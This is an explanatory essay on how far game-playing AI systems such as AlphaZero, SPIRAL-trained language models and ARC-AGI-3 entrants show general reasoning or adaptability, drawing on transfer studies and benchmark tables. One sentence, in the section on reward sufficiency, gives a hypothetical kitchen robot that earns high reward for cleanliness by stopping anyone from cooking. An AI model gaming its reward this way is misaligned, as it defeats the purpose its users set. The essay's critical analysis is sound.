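"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because avoiding hunger already requires them all. In the same way, the paper argues, a program that learns to pursue one goal well in a rich enough environment should acquire whatever abilities the environment demands.

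"Reward is enough" uses Go as evidence that a machine can learn many abilities by pursuing a single reward. Researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together, with only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same method led it to learn different skills in chess, such as keeping its pieces mobile.

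This is a good argument for the method, but it implies much less about any particular Go program. If a program acquires the abilities its environment requires, then a Go program acquires the abilities Go requires, which don't include using language or recognising objects. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment and acknowledge that the algorithms needed for richer ones may not exist yet.

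Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number cannot represent everything an intelligent agent has to take into account. They want systems to track several objectives separately, partly for safety. This makes no difference in Go, where only winning counts, but it would matter for a kitchen robot, another example in *Reward is enough*. A robot rewarded only for cleanliness could earn a high reward by preventing anyone from cooking.

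### What other fields took from AlphaGo

DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, makes a more practical case in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He describes later systems in mathematics and science as applications of AlphaGo's approach, but those systems borrowed quite different parts of it.

AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, is one of the clearest cases of directly reusing a game-playing system. In *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for a multiplication method into a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the method, and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic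 where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's learning and search with a language model. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Like the rules of Go, the checker determines without error whether an attempt succeeded, so the program can learn from millions of attempts without a human grader. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

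| System | What it shares with AlphaGo or AlphaZero | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Training loop and tree search | A single-player game about multiplication |
| AlphaProof | Reinforcement learning and search | A language model, with a proof checker in place of the rules |
| AlphaEvolve | The idea of searching many candidates and scoring them automatically | Language models rewrite computer programs, and the best versions survive |
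| AlphaFold 2 | Deep neural networks | Learned from known protein structures, without self-play or tree search |

AlphaFold 2 is the most famous system in the table, but it is the weakest evidence that AlphaGo's method is general. Hassabis presents the Go match as proof that the technology was ready for science, and that may well be why DeepMind attempted protein folding. But a win can encourage researchers to try a new problem without showing that the same algorithm works on both.

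None of these systems uses a network trained to play Go. Their success is strong evidence that learning combined with search works outside board games, at least where a computer can score each attempt reliably, but it gives no reason to think AlphaGo itself could do anything except play Go. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and expects a general system to use them as tools.

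### Bought skill and built-in knowledge

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests discussed below, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

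AlphaZero fits this criticism well. It played 21 million games to learn Go. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, less than one hundredth as many. To learn chess, AlphaZero started again from a random network, with nothing carried over from Go, and played another 44 million games.

A defender of AlphaZero can fairly argue that needing 21 million practice games hardly affects the method's usefulness, because a computer can play them in a day and a half. This is a less convincing answer to Chollet, because the method then depends on a fast and accurate simulator, and a program can't practice a task like a company merger millions of times.

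Chollet also distinguished situations that are new to a system from those that are new to its developers as well. This distinction matters for judging KataGo, which got better at ring positions after David Wu added some to its training. Wu and the people who had found the weakness were the ones who realized it needed them.

Gary Marcus made a different objection in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that the program did not learn its tree search, which people had designed and built in. The program also started with the rules of Go and a network whose structure suits a board.

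Marcus's description only partly fits the later MuZero, which planned without using the rules in its search. People had still designed the search itself, so that part of the description holds.

A system with narrow skills can still use a general method. Tree search contains no knowledge of Go, and close relatives of the same procedure work in chess and theorem proving. Marcus thought that AI needed more built-in structure. His objection counts against the claim that AlphaZero learned everything from nothing, while Chollet's counts against treating its skill as a sign that it could adapt.

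### Does playing games improve reasoning?

Researchers can test transfer directly with language models, because the same model can play a game and then take a mathematics test. The best-known experiment, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple trading game. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before every move. It received a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it won or lost, and saw no mathematics problems during this training.

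The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For the middle column, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning game records from a larger model instead of letting it play.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
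| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Kuhn poker has only three cards, but training on it alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together.

Other controls suggest the opponent mattered. Training collapsed against opponents that moved at random. The trained model improved at first against a fixed language model, then levelled off once it had found moves the opponent handled badly. In self-play, it kept winning about half its games because the opponent improved too.

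The first three models in the table gained far more than the last two. Those three are base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail the test because it rambles or puts the answer in the wrong place. Any training that rewards careful reasoning and a clear final answer could correct this.

The researchers' own game results support the same conclusion. Before self-play training, the base model won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash; after self-play on three other games, it won 99.8%. But the instruction-following version of the same model won 97.6% without self-play. Over six games, the self-play model averaged 59.5% and the instruction-following version 57.6%. Much of what looked like strategic skill may therefore have been the ability to give a usable answer.

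Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits shared by games and mathematics. They found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. This fits their explanation that the habit carried over. But good mathematics solutions often go through cases anyway, so similar percentages don't show where a model learned to do it.

#### Later replications

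Later studies found smaller gains. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the smallest Qwen model as a baseline for its own method. On the same eight tests, the average gain was about 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of that gain came from a single test, Minerva Math. The score on the AMC 2023 competition fell from 50% to 45%, a drop of two problems out of 40.

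The comparison isn't exact. Training took about 30 GPU hours in the *Stratagem* study and roughly 200 in the original, and researchers proposing a new method have little reason to get the best results from an old one. The untrained model's score on a standard mathematics test also differed, at 73.4% in one study and 65.8% in the other. That difference is larger than the gain from SPIRAL on this test in either study.

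Such disagreements are a wider problem. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined several papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that those papers had badly underestimated how well the original models performed. In some cases, the trained model did worse than the original did when the original was tested properly.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied SPIRAL to a Qwen model that could already reason well. The model's average score across seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8, but the entire gain came from two of them. Of the other five, its score rose slightly on two, stayed the same on one and fell on two, one of which was a set of graduate-level science questions.

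The most informative comparison is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, because it includes reasoning unrelated to games. They had smaller models imitate a large model's written reasoning, using the same amount of text each time. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| What the model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.5 | 43.1 |
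| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Many computer-generated games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Problems in logic, mathematics and tracking objects | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Computer-generated games, moves only | 28.8 | 8.4 |

The three games helped the Qwen model about as much as ordinary problems did. They didn't help Mistral at all, while ordinary problems helped it a lot. But games have the advantage that a computer can score them without an answer key, so the supply is unlimited.

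The last row may matter most for interpreting a win. Models that copied the moves without the reasoning became much worse at everything else. Whatever transferred to other tasks was in the written reasoning, which a specialised Go or poker program doesn't produce.

Self-play after imitation added 1.9 points for Qwen on SPIRAL's games and 0.2 for Mistral. Raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 helped more, increasing Qwen's average from 59.1 to 63.5 with the number of game records held constant.

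#### When training doesn't transfer

Training on a game can make a model worse at other tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training seven-billion-parameter models on BabyAI, a game about following instructions in a grid of rooms, lowered their score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.59 to 10.25. The score fell because the models no longer used the shop's commands correctly. Yet according to *GlyphBench* (2026), an earlier study found that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved results on WebShop. Whether training on games helps seems to depend on the game, the model and the format of the commands.

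One possible reason is the text a model was trained on earlier. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on mathematics, programming and science transfers well to other fields, while training on abstract logic hardly transfers. It attributes the difference to how much text about each subject was already in the models' training data. On this view, training on a few simple games can help a model use mathematical knowledge it already has, but can't give it that knowledge.

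The language model LoGos is good at both Go and mathematics, but its mathematics scores don't come from learning Go, because Ma and colleagues also trained it on mathematics. Being good at mathematics doesn't make a model good at Go either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% on a hard mathematics competition but did far worse than a beginner on Ma and colleagues' Go test.

Together, these studies make it likely that training on simple games can improve a language model's reasoning, though not for every model and by less than the first results suggested. None of them tested whether training on full-size Go or hold'em improves a model's mathematics.

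### Learning an unfamiliar game

A better test of adaptability is to give a finished system a game it has never played. Researchers define this test in several ways, some much easier than others.

| Test | What is new | Help the system gets |
|---|---|---|
| *GlyphBench*, first test | New levels of games it trained on | Practice on other levels |
| *MARSHAL* | Larger relatives of its training games | Practice on the small versions |
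| *SPIRAL* | Different games, such as Snake | A description in words |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformers | Five new Atari games | Further training on each new game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Different games with unknown goals | No instructions, only what it learns by playing |

In the *MARSHAL* study, practice on Kuhn poker helped with Leduc hold'em. This is real transfer, but between two small poker games with much the same logic. The Atari programs had to train again on each new game, so their results show only that earlier practice gave them a useful start.

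Good tests also need games that no model has read about. A language model can write hundreds of new games, but its code may not match the rules it described. To catch this, Li and colleagues have a second model write the same game from the description alone, and they reject the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the strictest test in the table. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in March as a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do, guess the goal and reach it. The games need no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random earns very little even if it eventually works.

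Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. AlphaZero would be of no use on a test based on that definition, since it would need millions of practice games and a reward that defined winning.

At launch, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored below 1%. Eight months later, the picture was completely different.

| Model | Date | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
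| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the Claude result in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

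The setup made a difference of almost 30 points for the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so its 100% on the adapted setup doesn't show that it is better at these games. The standard result is better for comparing models. The adapted result shows what a model can do when it is connected to the game in a way that suits it, which may matter more to someone who wants to use the model. Some of the credit for the adapted result belongs to the people who designed the setup.

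These results overturn the claim, still reasonable in early 2026, that general AI systems cannot work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. They also make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. Results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, had already weakened similar claims. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%.

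Chollet's criticism of AlphaZero still holds, because AlphaZero needs millions of games to learn. But it no longer applies to the best general systems, which can now learn some new games about as quickly as people. These games may be less new to the systems than to a person, because developers may have trained the systems on many similar puzzles. The games are also small, and quickly working out how a coloured block moves is not evidence that a model could learn to play Go well in an afternoon.

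### What hold'em adds to Go

Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times. Hold'em seems closer to real life than Go, because in most important decisions some people know things that others don't.

A program that wins at hold'em can act well when the value of an action depends on what the opponent believes, and it can use private information without revealing it. No result in Go is evidence of either ability. Student of Games used one method for hold'em, Go and a board game about a hidden fugitive, so methods for hidden information can work outside card games.

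The hidden information in hold'em is unusually easy to enumerate. A player who has looked at their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible hands, all equally likely before any betting. An employer has no such list when an employee asks for a raise and mentions an offer from another company. The claim may be a bluff, and the employer has to decide whether to call it. But the offer could also be real and unattractive, or only a rumour, or the employee might want to leave anyway for reasons that haven't occurred to the employer.

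The payoffs are uncertain too, and this can matter as much as the probabilities. A poker player who faces a $100 bet into a $100 pot wins $200 by catching a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. If the opponent bluffs 40% of the time, calling earns $20 on average. But if a wrong call really costs $200, because of some consequence the player has overlooked, calling loses $40 on average. A poker program doesn't face this problem because the rules fix the value of every chip, whereas the employer has to guess what losing the employee would cost.

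The employee's options are also open-ended, and include showing a letter, asking for longer holidays instead or talking to a colleague, while a hold'em player can only fold, check, call, bet or raise. Both sides may also want to reach an agreement, and neither Go nor heads-up hold'em tests whether a player can do that.

Methods such as ReBeL depend on these conditions because they calculate a probability for every private hand. Researchers have begun to relax them by having programs learn their own simplified model of a game, but so far the programs learn that model by playing the real game repeatedly. Success at hold'em is therefore good evidence about bluffing and reasoning under uncertainty when the possibilities are known, but weak evidence about decisions where the hard part is working out what the possibilities are.

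### Reading one claim closely

In the anniversary essay, Hassabis writes that AlphaZero "taught itself from scratch to master any 2-player perfect information game". Claims like this are fairly typical for game-playing programs, and Hassabis knows the subject very well.

AlphaZero's wins are good evidence of its strength relative to its opponents. It beat Stockfish and a version of AlphaGo Zero, both of which already played better than any person.

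If "master" also means that nobody can easily find a weakness, the claim is false. Programs trained to find weaknesses have won most of their games against a copy of AlphaZero and against KataGo, which uses much the same design.

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same settings, which is impressive, but this supports the claim that its method can master many games rather than any game. The method handles some simple games badly. One is Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from one of several piles. Anyone who knows a short calculation can play it perfectly. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that programs modelled on AlphaZero learned Nim with a few piles but struggled as the number of piles grew. The winner can depend on whether certain totals are odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

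AlphaZero trained a new network for each game, so the sentence doesn't mean that one trained program plays them all. "From scratch" also needs qualifying, because the program began with the rules and a tree search that people had designed.

The essay makes claims about competence outside games later, when it discusses AlphaProof and other scientific systems, but not in this sentence. Those are new systems with their own training. They support the claim that AlphaZero's method is useful in mathematics and science, but they don't show general competence in the network that beat AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go.
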